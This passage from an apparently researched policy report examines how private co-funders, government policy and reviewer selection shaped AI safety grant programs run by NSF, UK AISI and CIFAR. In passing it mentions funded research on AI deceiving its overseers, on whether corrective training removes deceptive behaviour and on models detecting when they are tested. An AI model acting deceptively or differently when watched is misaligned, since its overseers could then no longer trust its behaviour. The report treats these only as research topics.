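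The two sides also weigh evidence differently. Researchers can measure a hiring model's discrimination today and identify the people it affects. A catastrophe may never happen, but it could be irreversible, so waiting for comparable evidence would be reckless if the danger is real. Supporters of alignment research can also point to small-scale experiments, cited by UK AISI, that show signs that advanced AI could actively undermine its intended objectives.

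Some research would help with both problems. A tool that reveals a language model's reasoning might uncover a prejudice as well as a hidden goal. This may be why critics of the narrower definitions don't always oppose the research those definitions still cover. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* criticizes the US plan for eliminating protections against bias but supports its research on interpretability and control.

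The overlap has limits, though. A hiring model can do exactly what an employer wants and still discriminate against applicants, so better control over AI would not protect them. A model that treats every group fairly could still help someone build a weapon. A funder that cares about both problems has to pay for some research on each.

### Whether definitions follow the co-funder, the government or the year

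Government policy best explains why the newer calls dropped bias, and the year they were issued best explains why so many of them include interpretability. The evidence that the definition of AI safety depends on the co-funder is weaker, partly because co-funders, governments and technology often changed at the same time.

#### The co-funder

NSF's definition of AI safety changed with its partner. It funded work on fairness with Amazon and on rigorous evidence of safety with Open Philanthropy. Each subject suited the partner, and NSF wrote in the fairness call that building fair and unbiased AI was "an important aspect of Amazon's AI initiatives".

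But federal policy also supported work on fairness. NSF linked the 2021 call to a 2019 national research plan that included work on fairness, transparency and accountability. NSF also sought work on alignment in its 2023 call for AI research institutes, under a theme that Capital One, not Open Philanthropy, helped to fund. NSF therefore had reasons to fund both subjects besides the wishes of Amazon and Open Philanthropy.

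The UK programs seem at first to offer better evidence of a co-funder's influence. AISI used a broad social definition of AI safety when it spent only public money, and a much narrower one once AI companies joined the Alignment Project.

The order of events makes this explanation less convincing. In March 2025, more than four months before the Alignment Project began, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. AISI's *Grants* mentions no private co-funder for the Challenge Fund. The shift toward security therefore seems to have started before companies contributed to AISI's grants.

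The broad definition was also unusual for AISI, which had mostly studied AI models. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the systemic grants were meant to broaden the institute's remit. They may have excluded work on models because AISI was already doing it, not because AISI considered social harms more important. The Alignment Project then brought AISI's grantmaking closer to its usual work on models.

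AI companies could have influenced the government in other ways. On the day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, which became a launch partner of the Alignment Project five months later. The agreement mainly concerned the use of AI in public services and science. It shows that Anthropic had access to ministers, but not that the company discussed the scope of any grants with them.

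#### The year

Interpretability of language models fits the 2023, 2025 and 2026 joint calls, although their funders ranged from a philanthropy to AI companies and defense agencies, and the governments in charge had different politics. The simplest explanation is that language models became much more capable and widely used, while their developers still couldn't fully explain how they worked.

Similarly, NSF did not mention AI agents in its 2021 list of fairness topics, but by 2026 DARPA had written several challenges about systems that plan and act over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute says it has changed its research program in response to AI's capabilities and risks, but also to "government and international priorities".

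Employers still used AI to screen job applicants in 2025, and more capable models can discriminate too, so technical progress does not explain why bias disappeared as a topic.

#### Government policy in the UK

Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change" under its new name. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the name better reflected the priorities its team had "always focussed on".

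This was broadly true of the institute's tests of AI models, but less true of its stated aims and its grants. eWeek pointed out that the government originally wanted the institute to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. The institute's examples for the systemic grants included biases in transport planning and the risk of AI reinforcing societal biases in the emergency services. It selected 20 projects under that program and kept funding them after the name change.

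The Challenge Fund opened only 19 days after the announcement of the new name. Officials could hardly have designed it in that time, so they had probably decided to emphasize security before the announcement. Either way, the new wording of the grants matched the government's policy.

#### Government policy in the US

AI Forge's definition of AI safety follows policy most clearly, because DARPA took its three fields directly from the AI Action Plan. The plan also helps explain what AI Forge left out. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework, and it assigned research on AI and jobs to the Department of Labor and the statistical agencies.

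Critics saw the plan as a retreat from safety despite the new research program. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan called it a "troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI". He also pointed out that the plan relied on NSF for much of the work while the administration was gutting the agency.

These priorities depend on more than which party is in power. The 2019 plan that NSF cited in support of fairness research came from Trump's first administration. During his second, NSF canceled hundreds of grants related to DEI or misinformation, Eos reported.

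The imaginary bias audit would therefore face a different test at NSF today than in 2021. According to an NSF statement that the New Jersey Institute of Technology sent to its researchers, NSF would still support research on protected characteristics, such as sex, if this was "intrinsic to the research question" and matched the agency's priorities. The audit should meet the first condition, because testing for sex discrimination requires studying sex. Whether it met the second would depend on the administration's priorities when the proposal arrived.

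## Who reviews the proposals

A call's definition of AI safety determines which proposals are eligible, and reviewers then judge which of those are good. Experts who disagree about which dangers are most serious will often disagree about which proposals are good, so a co-funder without a vote could still get the projects it wants if the people who vote share its views.

### NSF's anonymous reviewers

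NSF's program officers choose the reviewers for each call, and NSF does not release the reviewers' names. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF invited applicants to suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid, though the officers could ignore either request. In a small field with rival schools of thought, avoiding two or three well-known skeptics could help an applicant a lot.

Two of the four program officers worked in the Division of Computing and Communication Foundations, which supports research on algorithms, programming languages and software verification. The other two worked in divisions for intelligent systems and computer networks. Officers tend to know the researchers their own divisions fund, so the review panels may have included more verification specialists than people from the nonprofits that do much of the research on alignment. This can't be confirmed without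 the reviewers' names.

As observers, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no formal way to pick reviewers. But a program officer new to a subject might have asked a well-connected foundation whom to invite.

About every four years, NSF asks a Committee of Visitors, a group of outside experts, to read a sample of a program's or division's files, including the reviewers' names. NSF's standard questions include whether staff chose qualified reviewers and dealt properly with conflicts of interest. The committees' reports are public, but they usually cover a large group of programs over several years, so readers learn little about any one small competition. The visitors also come from the same research communities as the reviewers and may not notice a leaning they share.

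NSF also publishes agency-wide figures each year, such as the number of reviewers and the share of proposals funded. These figures can't show whether the reviewers for one AI safety call mostly came from one school of thought.

### The Alignment Project's advisers

AISI has named seven expert advisers for the Alignment Project but not the panel that assessed the full proposals. The advisers' names and posts come from UK AISI and from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the press release for the July 2025 launch:

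| Adviser | Field | Listed post |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Université de Montréal; Mila, an AI institute in Quebec |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography and theory of computing | Simons Institute and University of California, Berkeley |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning | Head of the machine learning department, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Sydney Levine | Cognitive science | Google DeepMind |
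| Andrea Lincoln | Theory of computing | Boston University |
| Marcelo Mattar | Psychology and neural science | New York University |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI control | Chief executive, Redwood Research |

At least two of the seven have ties to organizations that fund the project. Kolter is on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to his website. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* already described Kolter as an OpenAI board member when AISI announced the advisers. At that point the fund's backers included Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but not OpenAI. OpenAI joined the funders seven months later, which meant Kolter was advising a fund that his own organization helped pay for.

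Bengio's tie is through his nonprofit, LawZero. It had raised nearly $30 million by June 2025, and Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy among its donors. As a partner in the Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences also funded a competition in which Bengio was an adviser and LawZero won a grant.

The advisers have no documented part in choosing the grantees. It would be a serious problem if they had chosen them. AISI's guidance to applicants does not mention them at any step of the selection process. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* quotes the government's announcement and lists no duties beyond those in it. An adviser could also have served on the unnamed panel, but there is no public evidence that any did.

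The advisers' documented role is to guide the project's direction and research focus, and in that role their views matter more than their employers. Lincoln and Goldwasser both endorse the project on its website, praising "approaches that seek to get provable guarantees of alignment". Their statements are so alike that one person probably drafted text for both, which makes them poor evidence of two independent opinions. Still, two theorists could be expected to favor proofs, and AISI's agenda includes a lot of theory. AISI may have picked advisers who already agreed with it, much as lobbyists in Hall and Deardorff's account pick legislators who already agree with them.

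The list also has few people who would question the agenda from outside. It includes two researchers who study the mind, but no economist, lawyer or public policy specialist. Even so, one of the three winning projects that UK AISI chose to highlight comes from economists at Yale and MIT, so the panel was evidently open to fields missing from the advisory board.

### A small field with few funders

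An agency that wanted reviewers with no ties to any funder would struggle to find enough. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list of grantmakers, reports that Coefficient Giving, which partnered with NSF under its old name, donated $400 million through 226 grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and Schmidt Sciences $10 million. Some of this money may be counted twice, because grantmakers also fund each other. Even so, a large share of the people who work on AI safety outside companies probably get part of their salary from Coefficient Giving.

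FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, is typical. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters. A researcher there could be an excellent judge of an alignment proposal but would have financial ties to a funder of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and a funder of the Alignment Project.

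Many of the remaining experts work for AI companies or used to. UK AISI says its technical staff of over 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's research sponsors eliminated most applicants to the Alignment Project, so the AISI staff's backgrounds may have mattered more than the panel's. Former employees have valuable knowledge of how companies build and test their models. They may also keep their former employer's view of which problems are worth solving, and some may still own its shares.

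Company-linked money is likely to grow. The bulletin lists no donations by the OpenAI Foundation in 2025 but expects $250 million in 2026.

Popular competitions make the shortage worse, because the best reviewers often want to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people could competently judge technical alignment proposals, and that 180 of them are ruled out because they get money from a funder of the program. If half of the other 120 are on a team that applied, only 60 are left. Three reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals would come to 303, or about five per reviewer. That average assumes any reviewer could take any proposal, but a cryptographer may not be qualified to judge one on psychology.

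An agency can find more reviewers by inviting experts from neighboring fields, such as software verification or experimental psychology. These experts have fewer ties to AI safety funders, but they may not know which ideas AI safety researchers have already tried.

### What conflict rules miss

NSF's rules for reviewers focus on ties to the applicant. A reviewer has a conflict if they wrote a paper with the applicant in the past four years or were ever the applicant's doctoral supervisor or student. Reviewers must also disclose any other relationship that could affect their judgment, but that depends on them noticing it.

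| Reviewer's tie | Do NSF's rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Works at the applicant's university | Yes |
| Wrote a paper with the applicant two years ago | Yes |
| Supervised the applicant's doctorate 20 years ago | Yes |
| Has a large grant from the program's co-funder | Not by itself |
| Hopes to get a job or grant from the co-funder | Not by itself |
| Learned the field in the same fellowship program as the applicant | Only if the reviewer thinks it could affect their judgment |
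| Shares the applicant's view of which dangers matter most | No |
| Has built a career on a rival method | No, though the applicant may ask NSF not to use that reviewer |

The middle rows matter most in a jointly funded program. A reviewer who hopes to please a co-funder may favor a whole kind of research. That would help many applicants a little instead of one applicant a lot, so rules about individual ties can't easily deal with it.

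The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's partners, has a stricter rule for the directors who recommend which projects it should fund. ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024) requires directors to withdraw from decisions about any party with whom they have a real or perceived conflict of interest. They can't see that party's proposal, and another director leads the evaluation. AISI has not published a comparable procedure.

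Even ARIA's rule, which would clearly bar a person with Bengio's ties from reviewing LawZero's own proposal, might not bar them from reviewing rival proposals. That matters because, when money is limited, a low score for a rival would help LawZero almost as much as a high score for its own proposal.

Recusal can also be very broad. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which collaborates on AI Forge. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, the foundation announced that in his government post he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's most experienced people out of some of its most technical work. If several experts in a small office had to recuse themselves this broadly, the office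 would depend more on outside advice, often from the AI companies themselves.

### Do closer reviewers judge better?

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from medicine. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1992 to 2005. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

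Close reviewers might simply like better applicants, so Li needed a fair comparison. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for years and have more influence, and temporary members with similar qualifications. Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the committee but different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers. She measured quality by the publications and citations that later came out of the proposed work. She could do this even for many rejected applications, because scientists often publish work from projects that NIH turned down.

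Committees were biased: with quality held constant, each additional close permanent member raised an application's chance of funding by about 2 percent. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when influential members knew the area. Li estimated that this benefit slightly outweighed the bias, so a ban on close reviewers would have made the funded research somewhat worse.

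Li's study is a good argument against filling an AI safety panel with complete outsiders. It gives less support for ignoring money that reviewers receive from a co-funder, because Li measured intellectual closeness, not financial ties. She also measured quality by citations, which are a reasonable guide to useful medical research but a poorer one for AI safety. If most of the field had the same wrong idea about where the danger lies, papers built on that idea would still cite each other.

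In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a medical school's research grant competition. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who did not know who had written them, and collected 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by unusual combinations of medical keywords.

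The two studies are compatible. Li's reviewers knew whose work they were judging and had already cited it, which suggests they respected it. Boudreau's evaluators saw only the ideas, and experts can find more faults in a subject they know well. Much of the favoritism may therefore come from reviewers knowing applicants' names. Hiding names would be hard in AI safety, though, because a specialist can often guess the author from the method, and funders reasonably want to know whether a team can carry out its project.

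The penalty for novelty is more worrying in AI safety than in most fields. AISI and OpenAI both wanted the Alignment Project to support new ideas, but if alignment reviewers behave like Boudreau's evaluators, such ideas would tend to get lower scores. A funder that picked some projects itself could correct for this, which is a reason to let co-funders score by their own criteria, provided they use that freedom to fund unusual ideas rather than convenient ones.

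Machine-learning researchers also seem to favor people who cite them. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues studied submissions to two computer science conferences. After controlling for paper quality and reviewer expertise, they found that reviewers scored papers that cited their work roughly a fifth of a point higher on a five-point scale. Conflict rules usually don't treat a citation as a conflict of interest. In a field where a few people wrote most of the early agendas, applicants can hardly avoid citing their likely reviewers.

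### How often would a second panel disagree?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 cancer research applications, with two to four reviewers for each. The reviewers' scores showed essentially no agreement. Two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

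The result is less alarming than it sounds, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects. Reviewers may agree on which proposals are bad and still disagree about how to rank the good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* that measured agreement can fall close to zero if researchers include only the best applications. But funders have to choose among good proposals at the end of a competition, as AISI did when it could not afford every proposal its staff liked.

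Experiments that include weaker submissions find more agreement, though not a great deal. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers judge 150 proposals on which NSF had already decided. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second trial in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

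| Experiment | Submissions judged twice | Different decisions | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals, 1981 | 150 | About 25% | 50% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 166 | 26% | About 35% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 882 | 23% | About 35% |

In the 2021 NeurIPS trial, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS is the closest of these cases to AI safety, since many people in the field submit and review papers there. A finished paper should be easier to judge than a research proposal.

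Applying the NeurIPS result to the Alignment Project gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of panel affects which proposals get funded. Two panels that each picked 60 of the 101 proposals at random would disagree on about 49 of them. If real panels beat chance by as much as the NeurIPS committees did, they would disagree on about 32. A second panel would then have replaced about 16 of the 60 winners with proposals that the first panel rejected. The true number could be higher, because AISI had already removed the weakest applications, or lower, because a panel reading full proposals may be more careful than a conference committee.

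A co-funder could exploit this uncertainty without anyone noticing. If a quarter of the winners could easily have been different, it could favor the projects it liked among the close cases, and all of them would still have respectable scores.

Adding reviewers would reduce the effect of their individual errors but not of a bias they share. Suppose each reviewer's score is typically off by 1.5 points, independently of the others. The average of three scores would typically be off by about 0.9 points, and the average of ten by about 0.5. But if all ten also score proposals for proofs half a point too high because they trained in the same tradition, the average will be half a point too high as well. An agency should therefore worry more about choosing reviewers who all think alike than about including one with eccentric views.

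In a 2017 study, Pier and colleagues found that discussion brought scores within a panel closer together but moved the scores of separate panels further apart. Persuasive members seem to sway each panel toward their own views. A funder's representative who attends as an observer and speaks even briefly might therefore affect more than one reviewer's score.

### Help from AI

AI could ease the shortage of reviewers, and computer science conferences have begun to test it. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomized trial with about 20,000 reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference (*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, 2025). A language model privately suggested improvements to some reviewers, for example where a criticism was vague. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which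 generally preferred the revised ones. The suggestions had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added a machine-written review, without a score, to the human ones.

Clearer reviews would help applicants, and a model could check every proposal against the same criteria. But models are trained on published research, so they may be as biased toward familiar ideas as people are, and using one model throughout would apply any bias to every proposal. AI safety programs would also have a problem that cancer research doesn't, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models, and the first two help pay for the Alignment Project. An agency that used one of these companies' models to judge research on the dangers of such models would need to list that model as a reviewer with a conflict of interest.

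## What the programs funded, compared with public-only programs

Agencies keep most of the review process private, but they announce the winners. If a co-funder steered a program, the grants might cluster around subjects it already funded or go to researchers it already supported. If the co-funder is a company, the program might also fund few projects that test its products. These patterns can also occur without steering, so the fairest check is to compare a joint program with one that spent only public money on similar research.

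The counts below cover 46 awards from joint programs: all 11 in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 24 of the 34 in the fairness program, and 11 of the Alignment Project's 60. The evidence on public-only programs is much weaker, consisting of one NSF award plus stated aims and grant sizes.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced 11 first-round projects totaling $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000. Eleven Foundation projects at the $800,000 maximum would have totaled $8.8 million, so at least three must have been the larger Synergy projects. The 11 teams come from 15 institutions, all universities except the Augusta University Research Institute. The list includes none of the independent nonprofits that do much of the alignment research.

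Many of the projects deal with machines or infrastructure. A Princeton team is developing a supervisor that watches self-driving cars and home robots and steps in when necessary. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are testing how power systems that use machine learning cope with rare events. CRASH, a University of Virginia project, creates unusual but realistic traffic situations, finds the ones that make driving software fail, and improves the software.

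For a rough comparison with other programs, each project can go into one of four groups according to the main problem in its announcement:

- Physical or autonomous systems, such as robots, vehicles and power grids.
- Language models and other generative AI.
- Unintended goals, meaning AI that is misaligned or deceptive, or that acts on preferences different from people's.
- General machine learning, for everything else.

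By this rule, five of the 11 projects are about physical or autonomous systems, four about general machine learning and two about generative AI. None is mainly about unintended goals.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Three of the four general projects study reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or systems that adapt to unknown environments. Engineers often use these methods to control machines, so someone else might put eight projects in the physical group. The two generative AI projects also touch on unintended goals. A Harvard team wants mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, and a team from UCLA and Illinois lists alignment with human values among its expected benefits. Someone applying the category broadly could therefore count two projects on unintended goals, but hardly more.

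If Open Philanthropy had controlled the program, one would expect different grants. The passages in the call that most plausibly came from outside NSF were about interpreting a model's internal logic and about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, but none of the 11 summaries mentions inspecting a model's internals. Subjects with a longer history in engineering were more common. At least three projects involve monitoring for abnormal data or unsafe behavior, and two involve testing under rare conditions.

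A co-funder can apparently get a topic into a call for proposals without the program funding projects on it. Perhaps few researchers who work on those subjects applied, or the reviewers, who probably included many specialists in software verification, preferred other proposals. NSF's summaries are also only a sentence or two long, so a project could include some interpretability work that NSF didn't mention.

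It is harder to check whether Open Philanthropy had already supported the grantees, because NSF named their institutions but not the researchers. Berkeley is on two of the teams, and Open Philanthropy had supported Dan Hendrycks there through a fellowship. But Berkeley has so many AI researchers that this is very weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had supported the ones on these teams.

These counts leave out the round that closed in January 2024. If NSF kept to its $20 million budget, it had about $9 million to award in that round, enough to change the counts considerably.

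#### NSF awards without a private partner

The proper comparison would be with several dozen awards that NSF made on similar subjects in 2023 and 2024 using only its own money. If those awards covered the same mix of subjects, Open Philanthropy's participation probably made little difference to what NSF funded.

NSF's *CAREER*, an undated abstract for a grant to an early-career researcher, describes work on "more human-aligned autonomous control systems". The project aims to estimate long-term risks from short-term observations and to design controllers that prevent bad habits from forming as people and machines adapt to each other. It also compares alignment with deliberate misalignment. The project would have fit Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but the abstract mentions no outside funder.

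NSF was therefore willing to fund at least some alignment work on its own. But if the award came after 2023, the researcher or NSF may have gotten the idea from the joint program. One award also can't show how common such work was.

The five projects on physical or autonomous systems would probably have been eligible for NSF's cyber-physical program, which allows another rough check. If NSF would have funded those five anyway, all projects cost the same, and outside funders paid $5 million of the $20 million, then the partnership redirected about $8.2 million of public money, or $1.64 for each private dollar. If NSF would have funded all eight projects in the broader group, the ratio falls to 82 cents per private dollar. Both estimates are guesses, since many eligible projects never get funded and NSF might have supported the generative AI projects too.

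### Fairness in AI

The fairness program made 34 awards. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counts 21 in the first two years. NSF (2021) lists 11 for the second year, so the first had ten. NSF made 13 more in 2022.

In one early project, researchers asked people what makes an algorithm fair when it helps decide who gets bail. According to Brookings, respondents slightly preferred an algorithm that kept people in jail unnecessarily at the same rate in two racial groups over one that was equally accurate for both groups.

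The titles of the 24 projects from 2021 and 2022 cover a wide range of subjects:

| Subject named in the title | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Health, education, hiring, law and public services | 5 | 4 |
| Speech, language and computer vision | 3 | 2 |
| Auctions, pricing and marketing | 0 | 1 |
| General methods | 3 | 6 |

The nine projects in the top row are the best evidence that Amazon didn't simply buy research for its own use. They include work on juvenile justice, medical care and making legal documents easier to understand. Brookings points out that corporate research funding might leave out subjects such as fairness in government's use of AI. One could object that a technology company has good reason to favor research on the faults of courts and hospitals.

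About a third of the projects overlap with Amazon's business. Six have titles about speech, language, vision or commerce. The abstracts of two more mention applications in face recognition and in predicting what people will buy online. Like the call's list of topics, this overlap is weak evidence of steering, because speech and vision are standard subjects in AI.

#### Projects that could test Amazon's products

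None of the 24 announcements names an Amazon product as something to audit, which is consistent with the worry that researchers might avoid questions inconvenient for the company. But several projects were developing tools that other people could use to examine such products.

The clearest case is a 2022 project at the University of Illinois on speech recognition. The team planned black-box tests of how well a speech recognizer works for people with regional accents, second-language accents or severe disabilities, according to the abstract in that year's award announcement (Amazon Science, 2022). Outsiders could run such tests on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, without the company's help. A vice president in Amazon's Alexa division welcomed the awards.

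A 2021 project on crowdsourced audits could be more awkward for Amazon. Brookings explains that people might install a browser extension that pools data about how a website's algorithm treats each of them, which could reveal discrimination that no individual customer would notice. Columbia researchers also won a grant to prevent discrimination in online advertising and pricing. Amazon sells advertising and sets prices for many products.

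These are good counterexamples to the idea that Amazon's money kept such research out, although Amazon could also use the results to fix or improve its products. Brookings found no reason to think NSF had compromised its independence. The grantees it contacted had no concerns about selection, though all of them had been selected. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from both NSF and Amazon.

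#### How the funders divided the bill in 2022

Amazon Science lists an amount for each of the 13 projects in the 2022 cohort, which allows an estimate of how much Amazon paid. The amounts range from $331,698 to $755,098 and total about $6.26 million, but both funders announced "up to $9.5 million" for the cohort.

The listed amounts are probably only NSF's portion, because ten of the 13 are below $600,000, the smallest total budget applicants could request. If Amazon paid the missing $3.24 million, it covered about 34 percent of the cohort's cost. It may have paid a larger share in earlier years. The final total may also have been lower, since the wording was "up to", and some grants may have grown later.

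Six of the awards are almost identical, ranging from $392,992 to $392,994. The 12 awards other than the largest, which went to the University of Pittsburgh, total $5,500,001. So NSF apparently had $5.5 million for those projects, set six of the amounts separately and divided the rest equally among the other six.

The equal division of the remaining money is poor evidence that either funder had favorites, but it does show how much the projects needed Amazon. Each of those six projects would have needed at least $207,000 from the company to reach the minimum budget. If Amazon and a university had failed to agree on a contract, NSF's grant would have covered less than two thirds of even the smallest permitted project.

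The investigators' names are public for this cohort, so outsiders could check how many already had Amazon Research Awards or part-time posts at the company. They could not do the same for unsuccessful applicants without NSF's help.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. The 11 grants counted here are those that AISI, CIFAR and some of the grantees' institutions described in announcements. They are not a random sample. None has a British lead institution, for example, and three involve researchers at Stanford.

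UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio:

- LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is whether designers could shape a system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
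- A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model will come out of training.

The four projects CIFAR supports are mostly mathematical. As Brooks describes them, one uses game theory to look for guarantees when several AI agents work together, and another examines whether corrective training reliably removes deceptive behavior. A third studies how models learn by using simulated physics data, whose underlying structure researchers already know.

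The fourth tries to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. If a language model did something dangerous once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests would miss it about 99 percent of the time. But over a billion requests, the model would do it about a thousand times.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more grants, one for a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system and one for research on the data that AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant for economists at Toulouse and Northwestern to study misalignment and trust between people and AI.

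Applying the same four groups produces a very different portfolio from NSF's:

| Main subject | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | Alignment Project, 11 of 60 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or autonomous systems | 5 | 0 |
| General machine learning | 4 | 2 |
| Language models and generative AI | 2 | 1 |
| Unintended goals | 0 | 8 |

The gap depends partly on how the projects were coded. Three of the eight projects on unintended goals are more about people's preferences or incentives than about what an AI system might try to do. Leaving them out and counting NSF's two borderline projects would change the bottom row from zero against eight to two against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

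Still, the most likely explanation for the contrast is that different agencies ran the programs. AISI wrote an agenda about AI systems that might attempt harmful actions and got projects on that subject. NSF adapted its rules from a program on physical machines, and many of the resulting projects were about physical machines, even though its partner was a major funder of AI safety.

#### AISI's own grants

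The institute's other grants were smaller and had different aims. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. The largest Alignment Project grant was five times that maximum.

*UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants* (Cummings, 2026) puts the program's total at about £4 million and lists misinformation, critical infrastructure and the way people use AI among its subjects. The total may just be the maximum grant of £200,000 multiplied by 20. The average Alignment Project grant was more than twice as large as any of these 20 grants.

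| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private co-funders | None named | None named | Several |
| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Main subject | AI's effects on society and infrastructure | Security and misuse | Misaligned AI |
| For-profit applicants | | Not in the stated eligibility | Allowed |

Outside money probably helps explain the larger grants, since a £27 million budget can support larger awards than a £4 million one. It explains less about the choice of subjects, because the systemic program excluded work on the models themselves and so could not have funded most of the 11 alignment projects. The Challenge Fund is a better comparison because it was open to proposals on safe and secure AI outside its priorities. A list of its awards, classified by subject, would be the most useful evidence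 to add here. If many were for work on misaligned AI, that would show the institute was willing to fund such work without outside money.

The Challenge Fund also asked applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have a reason to claim this even if it isn't true, but their explanations could show more about the effect of the money than a list of titles.

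The grant to the ELLIS Institute complicates the difference in project length between funders within the Alignment Project. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly. But ELLIS says its grant, which pays five full-time researchers for two years, came from AISI's parent department, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The recommendation may have been flexible, or the department may have been passing on a partner's money.

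#### Canada as a check

Canada allows a comparison in which the funder stays the same, because CIFAR also runs the country's public program of AI safety research.

*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the $27 million Canadian program would begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. In June 2025, the program gave ten projects $100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The Canadian government also paid for a later set of projects on the social side of AI safety, including one that CIFAR describes as being about misinformation and people's understanding of AI.

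The four grants through the Alignment Project were larger, at $165,000 for one year, and focused more on misaligned systems, which were the main subject of at least two.

A co-funder can adapt to a program as well as change it, and here the lead agency may have influenced its partner. Canada had a public program with its own priorities, joined a British competition, and funded research that fit the British agenda. However, CIFAR may have wanted to support that research anyway and found the competition a convenient way to do it.

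### Do the grants resemble the co-funders' own?

Schmidt Sciences, a co-funder of the Alignment Project, also has its own safety program. Some projects in that program closely resemble Alignment Project grants, which may be a sign of its influence. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games", which sounds much like the Canadian project on game theory. It also lists "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", which is close to the Canadian project on very rare failures ("five nines" means working 99.999 percent of the time).

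This doesn't look like evidence of steering, because CIFAR paid for both of the Canadian projects. Schmidt Sciences could still have given them high scores, but a simpler explanation is that several funders found the same ideas promising. For decades, researchers have used game theory to study groups of competing agents, and reliability engineers have worried about rare failures.

OpenAI said it wanted to support theoretical work outside AI companies, and it named economics and game theory. Several of the 11 grants also fit that description. However, AISI had settled its agenda and shortlist before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI most likely chose the program because it liked the research.

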